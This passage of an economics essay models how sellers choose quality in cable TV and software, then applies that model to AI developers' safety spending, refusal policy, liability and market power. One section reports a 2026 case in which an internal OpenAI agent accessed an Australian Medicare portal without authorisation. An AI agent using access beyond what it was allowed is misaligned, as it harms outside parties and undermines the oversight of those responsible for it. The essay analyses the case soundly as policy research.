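For the medium and large bundles, most of the fall in price comes from shrinking them, while for the others it comes mainly from removing the company's mark-up. In systems with three bundles, a planner who kept the largest one unchanged would charge $47.82 for it, $13 less than the company did. Making it smaller would lower the price by another $33. If the planner made both changes to every bundle, average consumer surplus would rise by 116 per cent and total surplus by 17 per cent.

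Smaller bundles would help only if they also became cheaper. At the actual prices, the planner would make every bundle larger, increasing the smallest by 55 per cent on average. As with a price cap, a little more quality is always worthwhile when the price is fixed.

The finding of too much quality also doesn't apply to most systems with one bundle, which are the closest match to Spence's model. Only about 20 per cent of them supplied too much quality, compared with 85 per cent of those with two bundles and 95 per cent of those with three.

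### How a better rival changes who is marginal

Before satellite, a cable company's marginal customers were people who might otherwise not subscribe. Satellite offered more channels at every level, so the company could now also lose its keenest customers.

Suppose a town's households have types θ spread evenly between 0 and 9, with 1,000 households per unit of θ. The cable company sells a bundle of quality 8 for $32. Without satellite, every household with a type above 4 subscribes. The marginal household values quality at 4 and the average subscriber values it at 6.5, so quality is too low for the company's customers.

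Then a satellite company offers quality 10 for $46. A household of type 7 would gain 24 from either service, so everyone above 7 switches to satellite. The cable company keeps types 4 to 7, whose average valuation is 5.5.

If it now raised its price by $1, it would lose 125 households at the bottom and 500 at the top. More would leave at the top because satellite is a close substitute for cable, while having no subscription is not. As with the newspaper's mixed group of readers, the company responds to the average valuation of its marginal customers, which is now

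(125 × 4 + 500 × 7) / 625 = 6.4.

Satellite has raised the marginal subscriber's valuation of quality from 4 to 6.4 and lowered the average subscriber's from 6.5 to 5.5. If the company improves its bundle by 0.1, it can charge 64 cents more and keep the same number of subscribers, but the improvement is worth only 55 cents to the average subscriber. So the bundle's quality is now too high for the company's current subscribers.

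The result depends on how close the two services are. If θ_L and θ_H are the lowest and highest types that buy cable, and s̄ is the satellite's quality, then with evenly spread types

marginal valuation − average valuation = (θ_H − θ_L)(s/s̄ − ½).

Cable quality is too high for cable customers if it is more than half of satellite quality, and too low if it is less than half. A satellite service of much higher quality attracts the keenest customers but leaves few people undecided between it and cable.

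Chu (2008), in *The Effect of Satellite Entry on Product Quality for Cable Television*, gives the same explanation. Households undecided between cable and satellite care more about quality than the typical cable customer does, and in many markets cable companies improved their bundles to keep them. Customers who care less about quality would have preferred a lower price.

Crawford and colleagues don't divide households into marginal and inframarginal buyers, because the households in their model differ in too many ways to be ranked from most to least keen. They draw theoretical support from Rochet and Champsaur's *Multiproduct Duopolists* (1989), which they read as showing that a seller may supply too much quality if its customers' main alternative is a high-quality product.

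To test the explanation, they removed satellite from the simulation. In most systems of each kind, the cable company then supplied too little quality. In Evansville, Illinois, the larger of two bundles was about 80 per cent better than the planner's with satellite, and the same as the planner's without it. But in two of four further markets they examined, quality was too low even with satellite, and the shortfall was larger without it.

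Some evidence doesn't depend on the simulation. A 1999 law allowed satellite companies to carry local channels, and satellite became a closer substitute for cable where they did. Cable bundles were better in those markets. Among cable systems that offered three bundles, the largest bundle had an average quality of 10.85 there and 9.53 elsewhere. But satellite companies may have introduced local channels first in growing markets, where cable companies would have improved their bundles anyway.

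### Why the two studies disagree

The studies cover different markets. In 1995 cable companies had almost no competition from satellite, while in the later sample satellite served an average of 15 per cent of households. The later study also found too little quality once satellite was removed, so both results could be correct for their own periods.

The two studies also use different models. Crawford and Shum's model allowed only for too little quality, while the later model allowed for too little or too much. In his lecture slides, Schrimpf (2018) lists more flexible preferences as the later work's distinguishing feature. An early version of the later study, which Crawford and colleagues released in 2015 as *The welfare effects of endogenous quality choice in cable television markets*, reported the same percentages and attributed the excess quality to those preferences. Its abstract does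 not mention satellite.

By 2018 Crawford and colleagues had examined two explanations for excess quality, competition from satellite and the correlation between households' price sensitivity and their taste for quality. They had estimated that the households most sensitive to price also tended to care most about quality. Such correlations are hard to estimate, so for Evansville they varied the correlation from strongly negative to strongly positive. With satellite present, quality was too high at every correlation they tried, so satellite is the better explanation there. Excess quality can also arise without flexible preferences. They note that the Mussa–Rosen model rules it out because its buyers' main alternative is a low-quality product, and that a high-quality alternative can reverse the result.

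The benchmarks also differ. Crawford and Shum compared each bundle with the efficient quality for its marginal buyer, while the later study used the full optimum, in which a planner chooses the number of buyers as well as quality. By that standard, a company with one bundle in Austin, Texas, supplied too much quality, even for tastes that imply too little by Spence's test. The results are consistent because Spence's test holds the number of buyers fixed, whereas the planner would have changed it.

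### Tastes and costs outside the data

The excess quality depends on satellite companies not responding to local cable companies. Crawford and colleagues had good reason to assume this, since satellite companies set their prices and menus nationally. A cable company could therefore come close to matching satellite's quality without prompting satellite to cut prices. A rival that adjusted to each local market might have pushed cable towards smaller, cheaper bundles.

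Even with the right assumptions about competition, the estimated surplus of the keenest households depends on the assumed distribution of tastes. The estimated cost of the planner's smallest bundle also depends on extrapolation. In systems with three bundles, its quality is 0.90, about a third of the quality of the smallest bundle actually sold, so estimating its cost means extending the cost curve well below the range those companies offered.

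In the 2008 version of Chu (2010), *The effect of satellite entry on cable television prices and product quality*, consumers as a group would have been 4.3 per cent better off if cable companies had responded to satellite only by changing prices. In the published version, they would have been worse off. In both versions, households with weak tastes for quality would have gained. The evidence on who gained and lost from the quality improvements is stronger than the evidence on whether they helped consumers overall.

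The estimates also don't show that a particular policy would achieve the optimum. Crawford's survey cites his research with Ali Yurukoglu, in which consumers would not have been better off if companies had been made to sell channels one by one, despite the finding that bundles were too large. And if companies charged the planner's prices, they would earn nothing towards the cost of their networks.

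Crawford and colleagues could not estimate such fixed costs, because a fixed cost doesn't affect the most profitable price or quality. They argue that this omission matters little for the choice of bundle, since cable companies pay for channels by the subscriber and quality in their data was not systematically higher in larger markets. However, Crawford and Shum had found better bundles in larger markets in the 1995 data, as would be expected if part of the cost of quality were a development cost.

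## Software and other products whose quality is paid for once

A cable company pays for most channels per subscriber, so a better bundle costs it more for every household that takes it. For a software company, quality is a development cost, because it pays its programmers once to write a feature and can then copy it to every customer for almost nothing.

Suppose copies cost nothing to make and developing quality s costs C(s). For a given number of buyers, the seller's and the planner's conditions are the same as before, with C′(s) as the cost of a little more quality. But when the cost of quality is per unit, admitting less keen buyers can lower the best quality, because it can lower the average valuation. With a development cost, the best quality depends instead on the total valuation, which each new buyer raises without adding to the cost.

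### Half the quality for half the buyers

Suppose again that a buyer gains θs − p, with θ spread evenly between 0 and 1 across buyers. Developing quality s now costs ks²/2, where k measures how expensive quality is, and making copies costs nothing.

If q people buy, the price is s(1−q) and revenue is sq(1−q). Revenue is highest at q = 1/2 for any quality s, so the marginal buyer has θ = 1/2 and revenue is s/4. One more unit of quality adds 1/4 to revenue and ks to cost, so the seller chooses s = 1/(4k).

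The average type among those buyers is 3/4. Since they are half the population, their total valuation is 3/8, and the conditional optimum is 3/(8k). At the full optimum everyone gets a copy, because extra copies cost nothing to make. The total valuation is then 1/2 and the best quality is 1/(2k). The monopolist's quality is half of that, and only half the population gets a copy.

When the cost was s²/2 per unit, using the average valuation and admitting the missing buyers had opposite effects on quality, which cancelled out. Here both raise quality, the first from 1/(4k) to 3/(8k) and the second from there to 1/(2k). Because the monopolist serves fewer people, it also has fewer buyers from whom to recover the cost of an improvement.

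The table takes k = 1.

| | Quality | Share served | Price | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's own choice | 0.250 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Quality 3/8, seller sets the price | 0.375 | 1/2 | 0.188 | 0.070 |
| Quality 1/2, seller sets the price | 0.500 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Best outcome if buyers cover the cost | 0.375 | 3/4 | 0.094 | 0.105 |
| Full optimum | 0.500 | everyone | 0 | 0.125 |

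A quality standard works better here than it did with a per-unit cost. The seller serves half the population at any quality, so a standard of 3/8 drives nobody away and raises total surplus by an eighth. But a standard of 1/2, the quality at the full optimum, would leave total surplus the same as with no standard, because that quality is worth its cost only if everyone gets the product.

The full optimum also requires a price of zero, so someone other than the buyers would have to pay for development. If buyers must cover the cost, a regulator does best by requiring a quality of 3/8 and capping the price at 0.094. This achieves about 84 per cent of the surplus at the full optimum.

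### Larger markets and cheaper development

With N potential buyers instead of one unit of population, the monopolist's quality becomes N/(4k). Jones and Mendelson (2011), in *Information Goods vs. Industrial Goods*, analyse this model and point out that in a larger market the seller develops a better product, sells more copies and charges more for each. With the cost used here, doubling the market quadruples profit, whereas with a per-unit cost it would double profit and leave quality unchanged. The optimal quality also grows in proportion to N, so the monopolist still supplies half of it.

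*Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2010) found evidence for this effect of market size. Daily newspapers, whose quality is mostly a fixed cost, are better on average in larger markets. Restaurants, whose quality depends largely on costs that grow with the number of meals, come in a wider range of qualities in larger markets. These findings support the distinction between the two kinds of cost but don't show how far newspapers are from the optimum.

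The shortfall is larger when development cost rises more slowly with quality. If the cost of quality s is proportional to s^a, the monopolist's quality is (1/2)^(1/(a−1)) of the level a planner would choose. That is a half when a is 2, a quarter when it is 1.5 and one thirty-second when it is 1.2.

Software studies that Jones and Mendelson cite put *a* between 1.05 and 1.49. Those estimates would imply very large shortfalls in value if twice the quality were worth twice as much to every buyer, as the model assumes. But the studies measure how cost rises with a program's functionality, and if each additional function is worth less than the one before, the shortfall is smaller.

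Jones and Mendelson suspect that Windows users have suffered from this distortion. They estimate that saving each of a billion users one minute per working day would be worth about $40 billion a year, with time valued at $10 an hour. Microsoft's total research and development budget in 2009 was less than a quarter of that.

The comparison shows how much a small improvement can be worth when a billion people get it, but it doesn't show that Microsoft neglected such an improvement. If every user valued the minute equally, Microsoft could charge each $40 more a year and collect the full $40 billion. If its marginal users would pay only $5 a year for the minute, Microsoft could collect only $5 billion.

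### When the seller can offer worse versions

In this model, a monopolist that could sell several versions would still sell only one. Real software companies often sell more than one. *Evaluating Pricing Strategy Using e-Commerce Data* uses data on new software sold by Amazon in 2005, including 32 titles that each came in a better and a worse version.

Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, study a seller that develops one product and can then degrade it at no cost. They give the example of Microsoft Word, where basic and premium subscribers get the same code but licensing flags switch off some functions for basic subscribers. To explain why a seller would do this, they let a buyer of type θ value quality s at

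g(s) + θs.

The first part, g(s), is the same for every buyer, and each further unit of quality adds less to it. For a word processor, it could be the value for basic tasks, which rises quickly with quality at first and then hardly at all. The second part would then be the value for advanced tasks, which differs between buyers. As quality rises, more of the value of an improvement comes from the second part.

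The planner gives everyone the same version, since replacing a degraded copy with the best one costs nothing. With the whole population counted as 1, the best quality satisfies

g′(s) + E[θ] = C′(s),

where E[θ] is the average type. The left-hand side is the average valuation of quality in the population.

The monopolist in effect sells each small increment of quality as a separate product. It offers the increment to everyone above some type θ, at the price g′(s) + θ that this type would pay for it, and picks the θ that maximises revenue, (1 − F(θ))·(g′(s) + θ). For the first increments g′(s) is large, so the monopolist sells them to everyone. For later ones it may earn more by charging a higher price and selling only to keener buyers, which leaves the rest with a degraded version.

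Let b be the lowest type that gets the best version. The monopolist stops developing when

(1 − F(b))·(g′(s) + b) = C′(s).

To prove that this quality is too low, Dall'Ara and Sartori compare the left-hand sides of the two conditions. Buyers with types above b are a share 1 − F(b) of the population, so they contribute at least b·(1 − F(b)) to the average type, E[θ]. That product therefore can't exceed E[θ], which is Markov's inequality. The seller also collects g′(s) from at most the whole population. So at any quality, the revenue from a further improvement is less than its value to everyone, and the seller stops improving quality sooner than the planner would.

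In the usual model of a seller offering several versions of a product, which Crawford and Shum applied to cable television, the buyers who value quality most get the efficient quality. When quality is paid for once, even they get too little, because the seller can charge them no more for an improvement to the best version than the buyer of that version who values quality least would pay.

The proof assumes that keener buyers care more about quality. Suppose instead that they care less, and that the concert hall replaces its booklets with a recorded talk, which costs ks²/2 to make and nothing to copy. If k is 1.5, the hall sells tickets to everyone. The marginal listener has θ = 0 and values quality at 1, while the average listener values it at 1/2, so the hall chooses a quality of 2/3 when 1/3 would be best.

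If k is 4, the hall sells to only 54 per cent of people and chooses a quality of 0.073. That is twice the best quality for its audience, but below the full optimum of 0.125, because the planner would serve everyone and so spread the cost over more people. A development cost therefore makes a monopolist more likely to choose too little quality, but not certain to.

### A different marginal buyer

With several versions, the decisive customer for top quality is type b, who is indifferent between the best version and one slightly worse, rather than the customer who is indifferent about buying at all. When the seller improves the best version, the degraded ones and their prices stay the same, so only buyers of the best version pay more. The seller can raise their price by at most what the improvement is worth to type b, who would otherwise switch to a worse version.

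Dall'Ara and Sartori draw their main graphs for g(s) = √s, a development cost of s²/2 and buyer types spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case the monopolist develops a quality of 0.65 and sells it for 0.86 to everyone with a type above 0.19. It sells degraded versions to the rest, the lowest with a quality of 0.25 and a price of 0.50. A planner would develop a quality of 1 and give it to everyone.

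Making the seller develop that better product wouldn't help the buyers of degraded versions, who would still get the same quality at the same price.

A law against degraded versions would make the seller offer everyone the same product. In this example, the seller would charge 0.79 and sell to the whole population, but would cut the top quality slightly, to 0.63.

The reason is that a further improvement is less profitable when the seller has only one version. At a quality of 0.63, a seller with several versions could offer the improvement to the 81 per cent of people who value quality most and charge them 0.81 per unit of quality, which brings in 0.66. With one version, everyone gets the improvement, so the seller can raise the price by only 0.63 per unit, the most that the least keen buyer would pay.

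| | Top quality | Share who get it | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several versions | 0.65 | 81% | 0.884 |
| One version only | 0.63 | everyone | 0.910 |
| Full optimum | 1.00 | everyone | 1.000 |

The ban raises total surplus by about 3 per cent, because the gain from giving less keen buyers an undegraded product exceeds the loss from slightly lower top quality. If development cost a twentieth as much, the ban would instead reduce total surplus by about 3 per cent. A seller limited to one version would price out 31 per cent of the population, who would otherwise have bought degraded versions, and top quality would fall from 7.06 to 6.90.

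The ban makes no difference if the seller would offer only one version anyway. That happens in the θs model, and when development is so expensive that the seller stops improving the product before it has any reason to sell a degraded version.

### Competition after the money is spent

Dall'Ara and Sartori find that when two or more firms develop products, the best quality on the market is lower than under monopoly. In cable television, by contrast, competition from satellite raised quality.

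In their model, each firm first decides how good a product to develop, without knowing what the others will choose, and pays the cost. The firms then see each other's qualities and set prices at the same time. Each can sell its best version and any degraded version of it, and buyers don't care which firm a given quality comes from.

Two firms can therefore supply any quality up to that of the second-best product, and they undercut each other until that quality is free. The firm with the best product earns money only for the quality it offers beyond its rival's. The other firms earn nothing and don't recover their development costs.

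This risk can keep all rivals out. If one firm is sure to develop the monopolist's quality, no other firm gains by entering, so monopoly is one possible equilibrium. In the other equilibria, two or more firms are active, and each chooses its quality at random so that rivals cannot predict it. No firm develops a higher quality than the monopolist would, and on average the firms make no profit.

In the θs model with a cost of ks²/2, each of two active firms picks its quality at random, uniformly between 0 and 1/(4k), the quality a monopolist would choose. The better product has an average quality of 1/(6k) and the other 1/(12k). The half of the population that values quality more buys the better product, and the rest get the other one free instead of going without, as they would under monopoly.

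With k = 1, buyers' surplus rises from 0.031 to 0.052. But the monopolist's profit of 0.031 disappears, so total surplus falls by a sixth. Part of the loss is duplicated spending. Sartori (2024) lists this among the costs of competition in *Competitive Provision of Digital Goods*, an earlier version of the work.

When a monopolist would sell degraded versions, competition can also give less keen buyers a better product. More of them get the best version available, partly because that version is worse than it would be under monopoly, so the seller has less reason to withhold it. Buyers who would have had a heavily degraded version may get the second firm's best product free.

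Whether this outweighs the lower top quality depends on how the development cost rises with quality. If the cost rises with the cube of quality instead of its square, total surplus in the θs model is about 3 per cent higher with two firms than with one. If development is cheap up to some technical limit and prohibitively expensive beyond it, both firms come close to the limit, and nearly everyone gets a product of almost the best possible quality at a price close to zero. But if the monopolist would have sold everyone the undegraded product, total surplus is lower with two firms. Adding a third active firm never helps, since each firm then invests less.

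The fall in top quality depends on the leader's freedom to sell degraded versions. Jones and Mendelson consider two firms that sell one version each. The weaker firm can then choose a much lower quality and charge for it, because the leader doesn't sell anything similar. The middle row of this table comes from formulas in Liao (2008), *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs*, for the same situation with a cost of s²/2.

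| | Best quality | Share who buy it | What the others get | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 0.250 | 50% | nothing | 0.063 |
| Two firms, one version each | 0.253 | 52% | 26% buy quality 0.048 | 0.069 |
| Two firms, any versions (averages) | 0.167 | 50% | quality 0.083, free | 0.052 |

With one version each, the leader behaves almost like a monopolist but improves its product slightly to keep further ahead of its rival. Software companies can usually degrade their products easily, which supports Dall'Ara and Sartori's assumption. Their assumption that buyers treat products of equal quality as interchangeable is harder to defend. Jones and Mendelson note that real products also differ in ways that suit different customers, which lets firms specialise and softens price competition. A firm with the second-best product could then still charge the people who preferred it, so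 it would risk less by investing.

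## A dominant AI developer's safety budget

An AI developer pays for much of its safety work once, as a software company does for a new feature. After it has trained a model not to leak confidential files, every user benefits. Monitoring conversations costs more as use grows, but most testing and training doesn't.

Suppose one developer dominates the market and sells a single model at a single price. It has enough computing capacity for half of the potential users, and that number stays fixed. Reaching safety level s costs ks²/2. A user of type θ gains

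θ + w(θ)s − p,

where θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term is what the model is worth without any safety work, and w(θ) is the user's valuation of safety.

The keenest users may value safety most, with w = θ, because a law firm that uses the model for everything has more to lose from a leaked file than someone who asks it for recipes. If the main danger is a stolen card number, users may all have about the same at stake, with w = 1/2. Or the keenest users may value safety least, with w = 1 − θ, if they are programmers who check the model's work themselves while hesitant newcomers depend on its built-in protections.

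In each case, the half of the population with types above 1/2 uses the model, and the marginal user, with θ = 1/2, values safety at 1/2. As in the software example, one more unit of safety adds 1/4 to revenue and ks to cost, so the developer chooses s = 1/(4k).

These users' total valuation of safety is 3/8 in the first pattern, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third, so the best levels for them are 3/(8k), 1/(4k) and 1/(8k). The developer therefore spends too little on safety for the law firms, the right amount for the card holders and too much for the programmers. Its sales look the same in every case, as with the two water towns.

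### Safety for users and safety for others

Now suppose each unit of safety is also worth 1 to people who don't use the model, perhaps because it makes the model less useful to criminals. The total benefit of a unit rises to 11/8, 10/8 or 9/8, and the best levels become 11/(8k), 10/(8k) and 9/(8k). The developer still chooses 1/(4k), since non-users pay it nothing. The table uses k = 2.5.

| | Developer's choice | Best for its users | Best for users and non-users |
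|---|---|---|---|
| Keenest users value safety most | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| All users value safety equally | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Keenest users value safety least | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Because cost rises with the square of the safety level, the best budget in the last column is 20 to 30 times what the developer spends. Those multiples depend on the assumed benefit to non-users of 1 per unit, but a much smaller benefit would change the verdict on the third pattern. A benefit of 1/8 per unit would make the developer's apparent overspending exactly right, and any larger benefit would mean the developer was underspending.

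A single number for safety combines different kinds of work. Some of it protects the paying user, for example by stopping an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) from deleting their files. The developer can charge for this, and the only distortion is the gap between marginal and average users. Other work, such as making sure a model can't help a stranger plan a cyberattack, mostly protects people who aren't customers. The developer can charge for it only to the extent that users care about those people.

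Users may even count some safety work as a defect. A model that refuses dangerous questions about chemistry will sometimes refuse to help with a student's homework. Suppose each unit of stricter refusals makes the model 0.2 less useful to every user and is worth 1 to non-users. If half the population uses the model, users lose 0.1 in total, so stricter refusals would be worth having. But the developer would have to cut its price by 0.2 to keep its marginal users, which would reduce its revenue by 0.1 for each unit. It would therefore leave the stricter refusals out even if they cost nothing to develop.

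As with newspaper advertisements, the developer may refuse fewer requests than is best for its customers as a group if its marginal users mind refusals more than the others do, or too many if they mind them less. In either case, it ignores the value of refusals to the people they protect.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

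Whatever harm there was fell on a government agency and potentially on the people whose health system it runs, none of whom had to be OpenAI customers. OpenAI explained in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, so the harm did not come from a product it was selling. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal agent that was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the safeguards typical of public models.

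A customer choosing between chatbots in July could not have known about any of this. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of a vast number of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September and said the review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Until the news came out, the breach could not affect what anyone would pay for the company's models.

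After that, OpenAI had plenty of reasons to act. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company promised money for cyber defences and a local task force. Some of the pressure may have been commercial. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (2026), describes the company as trying to restore the confidence of consumers as well as officials. So harm to outsiders can influence marginal users through news coverage, but only after a delay, and only if someone discovers the incident and makes it public.

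This was one case with small direct effects, so it can't show how much external harm AI causes. It does show that such harm can arise before there is a product or a buyer. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) had raised a related concern a month before the breach in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They warned that companies' internal use of AI may be hard for outsiders to see and may create risks that governments struggle to manage.

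### When the least committed users set the budget

Safety spending follows the preferences of the least committed users only if several conditions hold. The developer must sell one version at one price, earn its revenue from users, and aim only for profit. Users must be free not to buy and able to see how safe the model is before they pay. Real developers depart from all of these conditions to some degree, and the departures don't all change safety spending in the same direction.

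Large businesses may negotiate their own contracts instead of paying a single posted price. In the first pattern, negotiation leads to more safety than a posted price only if the developer keeps more than two-thirds of what the model is worth to each customer. A unit of safety is worth 3/8 to users in total, and a posted price brings the developer 1/4, or two-thirds of that. If the developer does the safety work before negotiating and then keeps half of the model's value to each customer, it collects only 3/16 per unit of safety, and the safety level it chooses falls from 0.10 to 0.075. If it could keep all of that value by charging every customer its full willingness to pay, it would choose the best safety level for its users.

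A customer can avoid this problem by putting safety requirements in the contract before the developer does the work. Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to be more averse to risk than consumers, and they want governments to demand safe products when they buy. If one large buyer insists on better protection and the developer builds it into the model everyone uses, other users benefit too. But a cautious buyer mainly wants to protect itself. A bank, for example, may pay a lot to keep its records secret but very little to stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

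The developer could also sell a safer version at a higher price. In the three patterns above, this would change nothing, because the developer would still earn most by giving all its users the same level of safety. A separate version matters when a few buyers value safety far more than the rest. Suppose ten hospitals would each pay 20 for a safety feature and 90 other users would each pay 1. Selling it only to the hospitals brings in 200, while charging all 100 users 1 each brings in 100. The developer may therefore build a feature it would otherwise have left out, but the other 90 users would not get it.

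Tiers are even worse for external harm. If only some versions have a safeguard against misuse, a criminal will choose one without it, so the safeguard won't protect outsiders. Selling safety as a premium feature therefore mostly benefits the buyers of that feature.

Users are not always free to stay away, either. A company that has built its own product on a model may need a year to switch to another. If its contract fixes the price for that year, making the model safer earns the developer no extra revenue from that customer until renewal. An employee whose firm has chosen an assistant may have no choice, because the firm is the buyer. The employee's safety then affects the purchase only as far as the firm cares about it or fears a complaint.

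### Safety that users can't see

The most doubtful condition, at least for consumers, is that users can judge safety before they buy. Anyone can test whether a model writes well, but hardly anyone can test whether it would resist an attempt to steal the data it handles. Gertz and Kilcrease expect large gaps between what developers and buyers know in consumer markets.

Suppose users notice only 40 per cent of any improvement. One more unit of safety then raises the price by 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the developer chooses 0.04 units of safety instead of 0.10. Users may well guess how safe the model is, but the developer gains nothing by exceeding their guess. It also has a reason to spend on protections that users notice, such as warnings, before those that would do more good.

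Disclosure and outside testing make more of the safety work visible, but liability can work even when users see none of it. Suppose users value safety only for the harm it spares them, and the developer has to compensate each of them in full for any harm the model does. Users then no longer care how safe the model is, so safety has no effect on the price. But each unit of safety now saves the developer compensation equal to users' total valuation of it, which is 3/8, 1/4 or 1/8 depending on the pattern. The developer therefore chooses the level of safety that is best for its users in all three patterns.

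Full compensation removes the Spence distortion because a court bases damages on what each victim lost. This assumes that courts measure losses correctly and that users don't become careless once they know they will be compensated.

If the developer must also compensate non-users for harm, it chooses the levels in the last column of the table. In practice it will expect to pay for only part of that harm, because victims may not know, or be able to prove, which model was involved. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a disaster ten times larger than its assets costs it at most a tenth of the damage. If users pay for safety through the price and the developer expects to pay for a tenth of the harm to others, it chooses 0.14, still far below the best level.

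The law may not even cover the harm. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it wasn't clear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law. According to Information Age, the recommendations that the government accepted included one to consider criminal law reform, with a suggested offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

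Liability can also discourage companies from reporting what they find. Suppose an incident costs a company 10 if it reports it, and has a 10 per cent chance of coming out if it doesn't. Silence then costs only 1 on average. For reporting to be cheaper, the penalty for concealment would have to be more than 90 on top of the 10. The Australian plan addresses this with penalties for companies that don't rapidly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents.

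The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026) argues that markets reward companies for developing more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. This is similar to the model's reasoning, except that in the model, markets also reward the safety that marginal users notice and want for themselves. Regulation therefore has most to add where marginal users don't notice the safety or don't want it for themselves.

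### Advertising and missions

A chatbot that charges nothing still has a reason to please its marginal users if it carries advertisements. Users put up with the annoyance of ads, as newspaper readers do, and a safer model can carry more ads without losing its marginal users. If advertisers pay 0.4 for each unit of annoyance, the developer earns 0.4 times as much from safety as it would by charging users directly, and chooses 0.04.

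Advertisers may also demand safety, since few companies want their ads beside a harmful answer. Their demand would favour protections against embarrassing output, which are not necessarily the ones that prevent the most harm.

Some developers don't charge anyone for a model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain that Meta was letting people download its Llama models for free at the time because this didn't undercut its main revenue, which came from advertising on its social networks. A company in that position can't charge more for a safer model, so it needs another reason to make the model safer, such as protecting the reputation of its main business.

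The last condition is that the developer cares only about profit. Korinek and Vipra doubted that this was true of OpenAI, which then capped its investors' returns and would pass any profit above the cap to a non-profit organisation, but they also noted the tension between its mission and its need for money. Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Neither arrangement sets a level of safety spending.

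In the model, a developer with a mission acts as if each unit of safety brought in extra revenue. If it values a unit of safety at 0.5 for its own sake, it chooses a safety level of 0.30. The table shows what different safety levels would cost the developer, excluding the cost of running its AI model.

| Safety level | Revenue | Cost of safety | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, the most profitable | 0.275 | 0.013 | 0.263 |
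| 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.113 | 0.213 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.063 |

Tripling the safety level costs the developer about a fifth of its profit. Raising it further to 0.50, the best level for everyone in the second pattern, would cost it about three-quarters. A developer that accepts the first loss for the sake of its mission may not accept the second, particularly if investors have a say.

### Does market power help?

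A developer without market power couldn't make either sacrifice for long, which suggests that some dominance might be good for safety. Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a related argument about innovation in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

Goldstein and Salib first argue that no developer is likely to stay dominant. Training the best model is very expensive, but training one nearly as good a few months later is cheap. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million, although that figure leaves out the research behind the model. If Goldstein and Salib are right, the developer in the example might dominate the market for only a few months at a time.

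Goldstein and Salib then argue that a little market power is useful. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize, found that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to push them to innovate, but not so much that they can't profit from their inventions. Goldstein and Salib think that AI may be close to this point, with about four companies at the frontier and many others close behind. They think that regulating price and quality, as is done with utilities, would be particularly damaging.

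All this concerns how quickly models get better and cheaper. Goldstein and Salib say they take the danger of catastrophe seriously, but they treat it as a separate question from market power and don't address it. Extending their argument to safety also requires showing that a company that can afford safety has a reason to pay for it.

In the example, the developer could raise safety to about 0.56 before making a loss, which is above the best level in all three patterns, but it chooses 0.10. Suppose a rival now closes and the developer can charge everyone 0.2 more. Its profit rises from 0.263 to 0.363, so it can afford more safety. But another unit of safety still adds only 1/4 to revenue, so it spends the same amount as before.

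Market power gives a developer more reason to invest in safety when it lets the developer profit from an improvement for longer. If rivals can copy a new protection within six months instead of a year, the protection earns half as much, and the developer aims for half the safety level. The argument that market power encourages innovation is similar and holds for the same reason. But this applies only to protections that users will pay for.

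A profitable developer also has more to lose from an accident. Suppose each 0.1 of safety reduces the chance of an accident that would close the company by one percentage point. If the developer's future profits are worth 5, a full unit of safety protects an expected 0.5 of profit, and the developer chooses a safety level of 0.30. If competition had reduced those profits to 1, it would choose 0.14. This incentive exists even when all the victims are outsiders, which makes it the strongest argument for market power.

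The company's profits give it only a limited incentive to prevent accidents, because it counts only its own loss of 5, even if the accident would cost other people 500. The incentive also depends on the company believing that an accident would close it. Gertz and Kilcrease worry that a dominant AI provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. A company that expects a rescue has less reason to fear an accident, however large its profits.

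Rivals also add to the cost of safety if another month of testing would send customers to a competitor. If that doubled k from 2.5 to 5, the developer's chosen safety level would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. The best level for society would hardly change, because customers who switch still have a model to use. Market power can therefore help by removing the pressure to release a model early, but it would only bring the developer's choice back to 0.10.

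Goldstein and Salib favour regulation and taxation over measures aimed at monopoly for dealing with harm to outsiders. Suppose the developer in the example had to pay a tax of 1 for each unit of harm to non-users. It would choose 0.50, and only 0.063 of its profit would remain to cover the tax on the remaining harm. A company in a more competitive market might have to close. Its closure would be a loss only if the model's value to its users exceeded the harm it did to everyone else.

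## What AI users at the margin appear to pay for

In late 2026 no AI developer was a monopolist like the one in the example. OpenAI came closest because so many consumers used ChatGPT, but the size of its lead depends on the measure.

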